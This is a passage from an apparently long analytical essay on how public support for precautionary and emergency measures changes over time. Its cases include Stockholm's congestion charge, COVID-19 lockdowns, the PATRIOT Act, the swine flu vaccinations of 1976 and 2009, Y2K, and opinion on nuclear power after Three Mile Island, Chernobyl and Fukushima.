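Eliasson favours the explanation that people came to see the charge as a different kind of issue. Before the trial, the debate was a moral one about whether driving was wrong and whether the mayor had betrayed the voters. During the trial, the share of negative newspaper articles fell from 39% to 22%, and the share of positive ones rose from 3% to 42%. The referendum then gave the charge democratic legitimacy. The centre-right parties, which had opposed it, won the election and negotiated a transport package worth about €10 billion, with revenue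 from the charge set aside for a new motorway bypass. This showed drivers that the charge was not a punishment and gave its former opponents a reason to keep it. Eliasson admits that parts of this account are speculative, but the political effect is clear enough. Gothenburg had less congestion and even stronger opposition, yet its politicians introduced a charge in 2013 after seeing Stockholm's deal.

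So public opinion and organised interests were pushing in the same direction, and it is hard to know how far support would have risen without the money. Approval among politicians and approval among their voters probably influenced each other.

The surveys also show that asking people whether they have changed their minds can miss much of the entrenchment. The share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 points between 2005 and 2006, and in 2006, 29% said that they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13% said that they had become more positive in 2006, apparently because many had forgotten that they ever held another view.

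Evidence from other cities suggests that it matters a great deal whether people vote on a measure before or after they have tried it. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, a campaign group's account, reports that Edinburgh's residents clearly rejected a proposed charge in a vote held before it had started, while opposition to London's charge largely faded once it was in force. Eliasson adds that attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, resembled those in Stockholm before the trial. But cities that expect permanent hostility to a charge probably don't introduce one.

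A congestion charge is also easier to like than most precautions. Stockholm's drivers could see emptier roads within days, but nobody can see a disaster that didn't happen. The charge also raised money, while an evacuation or a shutdown loses it. The charge gained support even among people who saw no benefit, which is encouraging for supporters of precautions. But those people had lived with the charge for years, and an emergency measure may last only months.

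### Support for governments during lockdowns

The lockdowns of March 2020 were huge emergency measures. In many countries, trust in government rose at about the time the lockdowns began, but researchers disagree about whether they caused the rise.

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses an online survey that happened to be running in 15 Western European countries from 2 March to 3 April. Seven of these countries began a strict national lockdown during that time. People answered on different days for reasons unrelated to the lockdown, so Bol and colleagues compared those who answered just before it with those who answered just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and other characteristics.

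After the lockdown, the share of people who intended to vote for the prime minister's or president's party was about 4 percentage points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the length of the answer scale. People's left–right positions did not change.

Bol and colleagues think citizens saw that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them. The main alternative explanation is a *rally effect*, in which a frightened public supports its leaders whatever they do. To test for this, they controlled for the number of deaths and for a steady daily change in support, and the lockdown effect remained. They also assigned false lockdown dates at random 1,000 times and almost always found no effect. Closing schools and workplaces had no effect on support.

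Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, challenges this with a representative survey of Dutch households over the same month. Bol and colleagues allowed for a straight-line trend over time, but infections were growing exponentially, and fear may have grown in a similar way. When Schraff let the trend curve, the lockdown effect disappeared, while rising infections had a robust effect on trust. As the virus spread, people's views of the economy also became a weaker predictor of their trust in institutions, which Schraff takes as a sign that anxiety was crowding out their usual judgements.

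An invented example shows why the shape of the trend matters. Suppose a lockdown has no effect on trust, but fear raises trust above its usual level by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 points in six successive five-day periods. The lockdown starts after the fourth. Average trust is then about 2 points higher after the lockdown starts than before. Allowing for a straight-line trend removes about half of that difference, but the lockdown still appears to have raised trust by almost 1 point.

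Governments impose lockdowns because infections are rising fast, so a coincidence like this is likely. Bol and colleagues adjusted for deaths, which should remove some of the problem, but deaths come weeks after infections, and people can be frightened by what they see in other countries. Schraff's method has the opposite weakness, because its flexible curve may hide a real effect if a lockdown raises trust just as infections take off. Schraff also studied only one country, while Bol and colleagues studied seven lockdowns with different starting dates.

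Even Dutch data can support the opposite answer. In *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science*, Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues (2021) estimate that the lockdown raised trust in government by 18% and trust in science by 6%. They used data from December 2017 to March 2020 on a household panel of 2,219 people, and compared changes in trust between groups. This method assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without the lockdown, but that assumption fails if fear was rising fastest in the same days. Oude Groeniger and colleagues also date the start of the Dutch lockdown to mid-March, whereas Bol and colleagues date it to 24 March.

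Other evidence suggests that the rise in trust came at least partly from fear. *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag* (2023) followed Dutch people from the days before the lockdown until October 2020 and found that fear of infection accounted for part of the rise. In *Who rallies around the flag?*, Hegewald and Schraff (2022) cite research that found support for governments rose when the first lockdowns began abroad, and that trust also rose in courts and parliaments that were not managing the crisis. Both of these findings are hard to explain as a reward for a government's own decision.

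Hegewald and Schraff's panel of 1,832 Dutch respondents showed a strong rise among older people and none among young people. That fits both explanations, because older people had more to fear from the virus and more to gain from the lockdown.

The safest conclusion is that imposing a lockdown did not reduce support for these governments in its first days. Whether the lockdown raised support is less certain, because nobody can observe the same frightened country without one. Schraff's doubt about the lockdown effect is therefore better supported than any exact estimate of how much fear contributed.

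None of this shows entrenchment, because these surveys measured support for leaders and institutions, not for lockdowns, and were taken before anyone could tell whether the lockdowns had worked. The rise also didn't last. In the Netherlands, 69% of people trusted the government at the start of the pandemic, but only 29% did a year and a half later (van der Heijden and Oberman, *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*).

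### When the law lasts longer than the support

The best-known argument that emergency measures become permanent comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the American economic historian Robert Higgs, though it is about governments more than public opinion. Higgs argued that government grows like a ratchet. In a war or depression, people demand action and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up some of them but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis, so the next crisis starts from a higher level.

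Higgs gave several reasons why the retreat is incomplete. Governments tend to use orders, such as conscription and price controls, whose cost is less visible than that of taxes, so people underestimate it. Courts that approve a power in a crisis set a precedent. Officials and those who benefit defend their programmes. People who have lived under a larger government also get used to it, which is close to rationalisation but spread over a generation.

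US federal spending around the First World War fits Higgs's pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to about $2.9 billion by 1927, still four times the 1916 figure before adjusting for inflation. But Higgs cared more about the reach of government power than about its budget, so the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 is a better example. Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in 1933, to close the country's banks. The law had remained available for sixteen years without anyone having to persuade the public to support it again.

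There are good objections to the thesis. Government also grew enormously in Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, so some of the American growth would probably have happened anyway. Much of the extra spending in the 1920s went on war debt and veterans, which were costs of the crisis rather than new powers. Governments also give up many of the powers they take in a crisis. Washington took over the railways in 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920, and it ended most wartime price controls in 1946. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, after a motorist who had refused to show one to a policeman took the case to the High Court.

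Higgs's ratchet theory is also hard to disprove, because he expects governments to give up some powers and keep others. A list of measures that lasted supports the theory only if someone has also counted the measures that disappeared, and people tend to forget those.

The USA PATRIOT Act is a useful test because sixteen of its provisions were to expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. The Act widened the government's surveillance powers. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate.

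| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It gave new end dates to the other two, on wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and on access to business records |
| 2010–2011 | Congress extended these two several times, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group, finally until June 2015 |
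| June 2015 | All three lapsed for less than two days. Congress then restored them until December 2019, but ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records |
| March 2020 | After one more short extension, all three lapsed, and Congress failed to agree on a renewal |

The end date delayed the permanent adoption of 14 provisions but did not prevent it. The other three powers lapsed after more than fifteen years, but the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

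Fear of blame is easy to find in this history. Days before the 2015 lapse, President Obama warned that an attack might succeed because the Senate had failed to act. Congress limited the collection of phone records after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting them in bulk, so new information about how the government used the law changed the politics. In 2020 the renewal stalled after President Trump, who accused the FBI of spying on his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto. Neither change required Congress to decide that the threat of terrorism had passed.

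A renewal vote is therefore weak evidence of whether the public supports a measure. Fear of terrorism faded in the years after 2001, yet Congress kept renewing the powers. In Stockholm, by contrast, a majority supported the charge in September 2006, when it was not in force. Only repeated polls on the measure itself can show whether support for it has lasted, and few emergency measures have been surveyed nearly as often as the Stockholm charge, which was surveyed six times.

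## Does a measure lose support when the feared harm does not come?

In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme after eleven weeks, and many people in Washington remembered it as a fiasco. This is an example of *backlash*, a fall in support for a measure and similar ones after people come to see it as excessive or harmful.

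The preparedness paradox suggests that backlash should be common. But in the best-documented cases, people had other reasons to be angry. The measure had harmed someone, officials had been secretive, the government had forced people to comply, or political parties had taken sides. The order of events helps separate these causes. For example, if people turned against a measure before anyone discovered its side effects, the side effects can't be why they turned against it.

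### A vaccine without an epidemic

Early in 1976, a new flu virus related to one found in pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 flu, the deadliest on record. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country by December, and Congress provided $135 million. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed these decisions at the request of Joseph Califano, health secretary in the next administration.

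One of the experts described the advisory committee's reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg as a grid of four cells, formed by a programme or none and a pandemic or none. Only a pandemic without a programme would bring avoidable harm, so the committee favoured a programme. Neustadt and Fineberg call this simplistic because it treats a programme without a pandemic as having no downside, although almost all the experts thought a pandemic would probably not come. If none came, the country would have side effects and lawsuits with no benefit, and the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that had pushed for the programme, would lose credibility.

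In a Gallup poll reported at the end of August, 93% of Americans had heard of the programme but only 53% intended to get the injection. On 11 October, ten days after vaccination began, three people over 70 died shortly after their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratory tests found no fault with the vaccine. Some deaths soon after vaccination were bound to happen by chance, because 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day. The states soon resumed vaccination and Ford got his injection on television, but from then on polls showed fewer people intending to get vaccinated.

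Weekly injections still rose from 2.4 million in the week of the Pittsburgh deaths to 6.4 million a month later, as more states got their programmes running, but fell to 2.3 million by the second week of December. Fear was only one cause of the decline. There was also little vaccine suitable for children, private doctors took little part, and almost nobody had swine flu.

In late November, doctors in several states reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and occasionally fatal condition, among vaccinated people. Early data suggested vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times more likely. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, gives a similar figure of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, and adds that flu itself raises the risk of the syndrome several times more than flu vaccination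 does. Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December.

The side effect was enough to end the programme only because there was no epidemic. At the rates above, vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths. Suppose the vaccine would prevent 50,000 deaths in a severe pandemic. Counting deaths alone, the programme is then worth having whenever the chance of such a pandemic is above 1 in 500. In March a reasonable person could have put the chance well above that. By December the only new case, in Missouri, was one that nobody could trace directly to pigs, and a very rare side effect was enough to change Ford's mind.

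Neustadt and Fineberg still think mass vaccination was a mistake, and their main reason does not depend on how things turned out. They argue that the government could have made the vaccine at once and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. They would also have asked the experts in advance what evidence would make them change course. Unlike the word "fiasco", this criticism fairly judges the decision as it looked in March.

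The people who turned against the programme were mostly those who followed it closely, such as journalists, doctors, members of Congress and officials. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and perhaps even favourable, since millions of people had heard of flu injections for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information. Party conflict explains little, because although some Democrats saw the programme as typical Republican ineptitude, it was hardly an issue in the 1976 election.

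Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf whenever it proposed a new preventive measure. The early signs were mixed. In February 1977 Califano released some of the vaccine for people at high risk, after a public meeting that the press praised for its openness. A year later the administration asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate high-risk groups against flu, and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Federal flu vaccination survived on a much smaller scale, but its supporters faced criticism over the 1976 programme.

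### The pandemic of 2009

Harvey Fineberg, one of the two investigators of the 1976 programme, later chaired the committee that reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of that virus, H1N1, on 11 June 2009. Several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect on that declaration, and some bought two doses per person. Most people who caught the virus had only mild symptoms.

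By December 2009 a member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) had put forward a motion entitled "Faked pandemics". PACE asked the British politician Paul Flynn to investigate. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, concluded that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people without good reason, and that secrecy had raised suspicions about drug companies' influence. He feared that the public would lose confidence in health authorities, which could be disastrous if the next pandemic were worse. PACE (2010) endorsed these conclusions on 24 June.

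Fineberg's committee answered critics of WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It held that they could reasonably judge WHO only by what WHO knew at the time, which is the standard rule against outcome bias. In the first months, 58 of 899 hospital patients in Mexico became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Scientific advisers to the US president said that 30,000 to 90,000 Americans could die, which turned out to be about five times too high, but countries had to order their vaccine long before anyone could know that. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO, which had declared the pandemic later than it might have.

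The pandemic also did more harm than the argument suggests. Flynn's own report gives almost 18,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths up to April 2010, and in the United States 87% of those who died were under 65. The committee reports that American children were seven times as likely to die as in a typical flu season, and working-age adults twelve times as likely. Critics were comparing these deaths with the far larger number that experts had feared. A measure can therefore look excessive even when real harm occurs, if officials have led people to expect much more.

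The critics were largely right about secrecy. WHO's review committee found that the organisation had changed its online descriptions of a pandemic without notice or explanation. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, although five of them and an additional adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. The committee found none of this corrupt but said it fed suspicion. These complaints would have been just as valid if millions had died, though probably fewer people would have pursued them.

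Distrust of one measure can spread to others, which is called *spillover*. The clearest sign of it comes from France, where the government ordered 94 million doses but fewer than one in ten people took the vaccine. In national surveys, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Some spillover is reasonable, because a person who thinks an agency exaggerated one danger has a reason to discount its next warning. Refusing a measles vaccine for that reason is a serious overreaction.

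In August 2010 Finland and Sweden reported cases of narcolepsy, a serious sleep disorder, in young people who had received Pandemrix, one of the vaccines, and later studies confirmed a link. PACE had already voted and the French interviews were over by then, so neither was a reaction to this harm. The mild outcome probably strengthened existing distrust in France, but it cannot explain all of it, because most people who refused the vaccine did so in the autumn of 2009, when nobody knew how the winter would end.

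### The computer bug of the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated that American governments and companies would spend about $100 billion on the problem, known as Y2K. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. These estimates are rough, partly because many firms replaced old systems that they would soon have replaced anyway.

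Very little broke on 1 January 2000. Sceptics, such as the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries and small firms that had prepared much less also had few serious problems. Italy and Russia are common examples. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old software, and that many of their organisations could install programs that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. If so, those countries had few problems partly because of the American repairs, and their experience is weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary.

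Engineers knew the Y2K bug was real because they could set a test machine's clock forward and watch a program fail. This was better evidence than a quiet New Year, but it doesn't show that repairing everything in advance was worthwhile. A company could instead have repaired its vital systems and fixed the rest as they failed. That would have been cheaper if failures were obvious, but some were not. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff took months to notice that it had given more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome.

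The argument was never settled because the two sides disagree about what would have happened if a large economy had repaired only its vital systems and kept everything else the same. None did, and the policy could not be tested after 2000 because the date change would not happen again.

Y2K comes closest of these cases to showing the effect of a quiet outcome alone, because the repairs harmed almost nobody, companies paid for most of them, and no major party campaigned against them. Many people later called the bug a hoax, but it is hard to name a measure that lost support as a result. This suggests that a quiet outcome alone is more likely to lead to jokes than to backlash. The evidence is weak, though, because governments never had to ask for the same precaution again and few members of the public had given anything up for it.

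### No reward is not the same as punishment

Politicians may have little reason to prevent disasters even if voters don't resent prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief payments after a disaster, and doubling those payments raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point. But on average voters did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or training for firefighters, although each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage before the next election and about $15 in the long run.

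Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Voters can easily value a relief cheque, but they can't see how bad a flood would have been without the flood wall. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. The benefit of prevention may also arrive after the president who paid for it has left office. The election results cannot show which of these reasons matters most.

They also can't show whether voters dislike preparedness or just don't hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people in two large national surveys. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief, and said they would reward candidates who provided it. Many mentioned prevention before the interviewers did. The support also extended to actual votes, where local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention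 passed about as often as other measures.

Both findings can be true if people like prevention but rarely notice it. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their voters cared more about relief than about prevention. A legislator who believes this won't advertise a flood wall, so voters won't learn about it or reward it, which seems to confirm the belief.

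This helps to explain why Y2K and flood protection produced so little anger. People don't see the harm that an ordinary precaution prevents, but they hardly notice its cost either, since few taxpayers know what they paid for it. Everybody notices the burden of an emergency measure such as an evacuation or a lockdown, and if they can't see the harm it prevented, they see only the burden. The surveys on prevention are therefore of little use for predicting how people will judge an emergency measure, because respondents were not being asked to accept a burden such as staying at home for two months.

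### Compulsion

Being forced to comply gives people another reason to be angry. In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of *reactance*, the resistance people feel when someone threatens a freedom they thought they had. They may want the forbidden thing more than before and turn against whoever forbade it.

In an experiment published in 2016, Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm showed that reactance can spread from one measure to another. Participants made decisions about two imaginary vaccinations. The first was compulsory for some and voluntary for others, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion made people who already had a negative view of vaccination angrier and reduced their uptake of the second vaccine by 39%. People with a positive view did not react this way. Because the vaccines were imaginary, the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic,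 but the result shows that a measure can reduce support for the next one before anyone knows whether the first was needed.

According to the finding discussed earlier, people resist a restriction most while they think they can still stop it. A smoking ban is permanent, so smokers have a reason to accept it. A government usually imposes an emergency measure for a few weeks and then decides whether to extend it. Each decision gives opponents a new chance to win, so reactance may last as long as the measure does. This would be one reason to expect less entrenchment for lockdowns than for road charges, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

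The vaccinations of 1976 and 2009 were voluntary for nearly everyone, and the Y2K repairs hardly affected people's freedom. Among these cases, only the COVID-19 measures combined high costs with large-scale compulsion.

### The laws that followed COVID-19

The feared harm did come with COVID-19, which had killed more than 650,000 Americans by September 2021. That month Kaiser Health News, a US news service, counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening governments' powers to protect public health. By March 2023 the *Washington Post* counted at least 30. Some of these laws limit how long emergency orders can last. Others ban mask or vaccine requirements, or let elected politicians overrule health officials.

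The feared harm had come, so these laws cannot be a reaction to its absence. Party conflict is a much better explanation, because Republicans controlled nearly all the legislatures that passed them, but it may not be a complete one. In May 2021, six months after Pennsylvania voted for Joe Biden, its voters narrowly approved a measure that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. However, turnout was low, and people can want legislators to share in such decisions without thinking that the lockdowns were wrong.

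The laws will constrain the next response whatever the public thinks by then. Governments in these states came out of the crisis with less power, contrary to Higgs's ratchet theory, which predicts that governments gain power after each crisis. A limit on emergency powers can become entrenched just as the powers themselves can, because a later legislature needs a majority to repeal it.

Public opinion changed less than the laws might suggest. In a February 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 44% of Americans said the restrictions in their area had been about right, 38% said there should have been fewer, and 18% said there should have been more. Most Republicans said there should have been fewer, but few Democrats did. In April 2020, 32% had told Pew that they worried more about states lifting restrictions too slowly than too quickly. The questions differ, so the rise from 32% to 38% is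 only a rough guide, but it doesn't look like a collapse in support. The bigger change may have been in how much the critics cared and how well they were organised, which neither question measured.

### Remembering the danger differently

People who look back on a measure often misremember how dangerous things seemed at the time. For *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (2023), Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues asked 1,644 Germans in late 2022 to recall answers they had given in the first year of the pandemic. On a scale from 1 to 7, vaccinated people had rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on average but remembered rating it at 4.30. Unvaccinated people tended to remember less worry than they had reported.

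Memories were more distorted among people for whom being vaccinated, or unvaccinated, was important to their identity. Greater distortion was also correlated with more extreme judgments of the government. People who remember being frightened can easily justify the measures, while those who remember being calm will find them excessive. But the correlations were modest, at 0.24 to 0.36 in three studies, and they can't show whether the distortion or the judgment came first. People who decide that the lockdowns were wrong may adjust their memories to match.

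Sprengholz and colleagues then tried to improve people's memories. In a study of 3,105 Germans and Austrians, neither a warning about biased memory nor better odds in a €100 lottery made a significant difference. In another study, a chance to win €25 for an accurate answer reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The money did not help people remember what time of day they had taken the earlier survey, which suggests that the bias came partly from how they wanted to remember the pandemic, not only from forgetting. All 906 participants in that study were vaccinated, so it is unclear whether money would affect unvaccinated people the same way.

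This kind of memory makes a quiet outcome even harder to judge. The observer in the earlier worked example had fixed starting beliefs, but real people may also misremember theirs. Two neighbours who were equally worried in 2020 could each honestly say three years later that events had proved them right, and only surveys taken at the time could correct them.

The last of the four studies asked 5,121 people in ten countries whether they wanted to punish politicians and scientists for their handling of COVID-19, and whether they would comply with rules in a future pandemic. The share who strongly wanted to punish politicians ranged from 19% in Sweden to 49% in Mexico, and for scientists it ranged from 12% in Sweden to 27% in Italy. People who thought the measures had been inappropriate had a much stronger wish to punish. In every country except Japan, they were also less willing to comply with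 future rules, although the link ranged from weak in Mexico to fairly strong in Germany.

Most people were nevertheless willing to comply again. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning from the past* that 84% of Mexicans and 64% of Americans intended to follow the rules in a similar pandemic. Japan had the lowest share, at 49%. Mexicans had both the strongest wish to punish politicians and the greatest willingness to comply. The question about punishment did not ask what the politicians had done wrong, so one possible reason is that many Mexicans blamed their government for doing too little. Pollsters who find anger about an emergency measure should ask whether people wanted less of it or more.

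## How long do shifts in opinion after an accident or attack last?

Public opinion can shift within days when a feared harm occurs, and much of that shift can reverse within months. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who didn't by 26 percentage points. The lead fell to 1 point shortly afterwards, but was back up to 19 by August.

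Opinion often recovers within months or a few years after an accident or attack, but in some countries the shift has lasted a decade or more. Laws and agencies that governments create while people are alarmed usually outlast the alarm.

### Three theories

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they lead to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island did no visible damage and came in the middle of a polarised debate, so its results were less concrete. Interest groups also affect what happens after an event by trying to expand or contain the issue, as Birkland (1998) describes in *Focusing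 Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. This theory predicts a burst of attention, and new laws where someone is ready to use that attention, but it doesn't predict how long people's attitudes will stay changed.

The American economist Anthony Downs expected attention to fade even if the problem remained. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that someone can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the way things are. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to a newer issue. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes founded when attention was highest almost always survive.

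*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this with 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This agrees with Downs but is weak evidence, because the federal government as a whole was growing and, for areas that peaked in the 1940s, the only earlier data are from 1933 to 1939.

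Demand for a policy may also fade because people got what they asked for. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposes a relation that can be written as:

R = W − P

W is how much of a policy people want, P is how much is in force, and R is W minus P. People ask for more of the policy when R is positive and less when it is negative. A thermostat works in a similar way, turning off the heat once the room is warm enough.

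Suppose the level of security people want (W) and the level that policy provides (P) are both 50, so the difference between them (R) is 0. An attack raises W to 80 and R to 30. The government then passes laws that raise P to 70, and R falls to 10 although nobody has become less afraid. If fear later fades and W drops to 60, R becomes −10. People now tell pollsters that the government has gone too far, even though they still want more security than they did before the attack.

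Wlezien tested the model on US defence spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured opinion as the share of people who thought the country spent too little minus the share who thought it spent too much. For each extra 1% that Congress appropriated, after inflation, this balance fell by about 2.7 points. The balance rose when Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union grew, which Wlezien used as a stand-in for W. He had only 15 yearly observations, but the pattern held when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

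For social programmes the response was much weaker, about 0.2 points for each 1%, and people mostly reacted to total social spending rather than each programme's budget. The thermostat works only if people notice what the government has done. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues also limit the thermostat to partisan issues, and argue that opinion on issues of cultural change follows long trends.

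The thermostat model is consistent with the growing support for Stockholm's congestion charge, because people can approve of a charge without wanting a higher one. But W must have risen after the charge began, and the model doesn't explain why.

### Three nuclear accidents

The polls on Three Mile Island come from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviews more than forty surveys from the nine months after the accident. Supporters' recovery to a 19-point lead in August didn't last. In late October a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and two polls that autumn found more opponents of new plants than supporters. By January 1980 supporters were ahead again, by 12 points. News about an old accident can evidently reduce support without any new harm.

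People's views on the safety of nuclear plants changed much less than their views on building them. In October 1978, 64% of Americans thought the plants were very or somewhat safe, and in the week after the accident 67% did, although fewer chose "very safe". *Resources* suggests that the accident was ambiguous. Supporters felt reassured because nobody was visibly hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Dillon and Tinsley found the same two readings of near misses in their experiments.

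Opinion had also begun to turn before the accident. In October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% accepted one, and a poll taken just after the accident found almost no change. The wording of the questions affected poll results more than the accident did. Opposition to new plants varied by 40 points depending on how strongly the question assured people of the plants' safety.

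The 1979 recovery in American support for nuclear power looks temporary when viewed over a longer period. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that support had been falling since the mid-1970s and that opponents were in the majority by the 1980s. An analyst who stopped in August 1979 would have concluded that opinion had nearly recovered, while one who compared 1975 with 1985 might have blamed the accident for a decline that began before it.

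The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. In the polls that Bauer and colleagues collected, support for nuclear power in the typical country fell about three times as much after Chernobyl as after Three Mile Island, and twice as much as after Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The comparison is rough because the polls cover 11 countries for Three Mile Island, 17 for Chernobyl and 32 for Fukushima. According to the studies they review, support in Europe rebounded after Chernobyl but settled below its earlier level.

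A poll taken months after an accident can show a recovery in opinion that doesn't last, as happened in the Netherlands after Chernobyl. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* followed a sample of Dutch citizens who had answered questions two months before the accident. Their hostility to nuclear energy had risen one month after the accident and eased by six months, but at 19 months it was higher than at any earlier point. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) report that about 60% of the Dutch had a negative attitude to large-scale nuclear energy from 1986 to 1993, and that almost 90% opposed building new plants.

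At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the reactors' backup power. Using polls from 23 countries up to 2012, Bauer and colleagues estimate that the accident lowered support for nuclear power abroad by about 9 percentage points among people with an opinion. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) found a smaller fall, from 51% to 46.5%, among 23,331 people in 41 countries. The two figures come from different countries and questions, and Latré and colleagues' data come from interviews held only after the accident, in which people were asked to recall their earlier views.

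### Why some countries changed more than others

After Fukushima, support for nuclear power fell by 19 points in Iraq and 14 in China but only 1 in Colombia, and it didn't fall at all in Spain, according to Latré and colleagues' data. An earlier analysis of the same survey found that support fell more in countries further from Japan. Latré and colleagues used a model that suits the data better, with answers grouped by person and people grouped by country, and found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan.

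Even the link with distance disappeared when Latré and colleagues left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. They also found larger falls in countries that were building reactors, but not when they left out China and Russia. Neither existing nuclear power nor press freedom made a clear difference to the size of the fall. With only 41 countries and many possible explanations, two or three countries can easily produce a pattern.

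Bauer and colleagues think memory explains more than geography. In 11 countries with polls on both accidents, those that reacted most strongly to Chernobyl also reacted most strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. They argue that a society interprets a distant accident through the images and arguments it already has. This is plausible, but Italy had the largest fall both times, and one extreme country can greatly raise a correlation among only 11.

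A fall in support doesn't automatically change policy. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, studied 12 democracies for two years after the accident. Their evidence suggests that governments are more likely to change policy when intense protest matches public opinion and has the support of major political allies, which they offer as a hypothesis for others to test. Britain differed from Germany. *Climate policies after Fukushima* reports that the British debate was muted and that energy policy stayed essentially the same.

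### Germany, Japan and the United States after Fukushima

In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by 12 years on average. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors shut down. That summer, parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

Fukushima changed the timing of Germany's nuclear phase-out, but an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel was largely returning to a plan she had undone a few months before. Uekoetter (2012) argues that the German nuclear industry had been in decline for more than three decades. Long before the tsunami, Germany had the protest movement and political allies that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

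In June 2011, 54% of Germans thought the country's exit from nuclear power was right, according to the DeutschlandTrend poll for the broadcaster ARD. In April 2023, the month the last three reactors closed, 34% thought it was right and 59% thought it was wrong. In a survey by the polling firm Innofact in spring 2025, 55% wanted the country to return to nuclear power.

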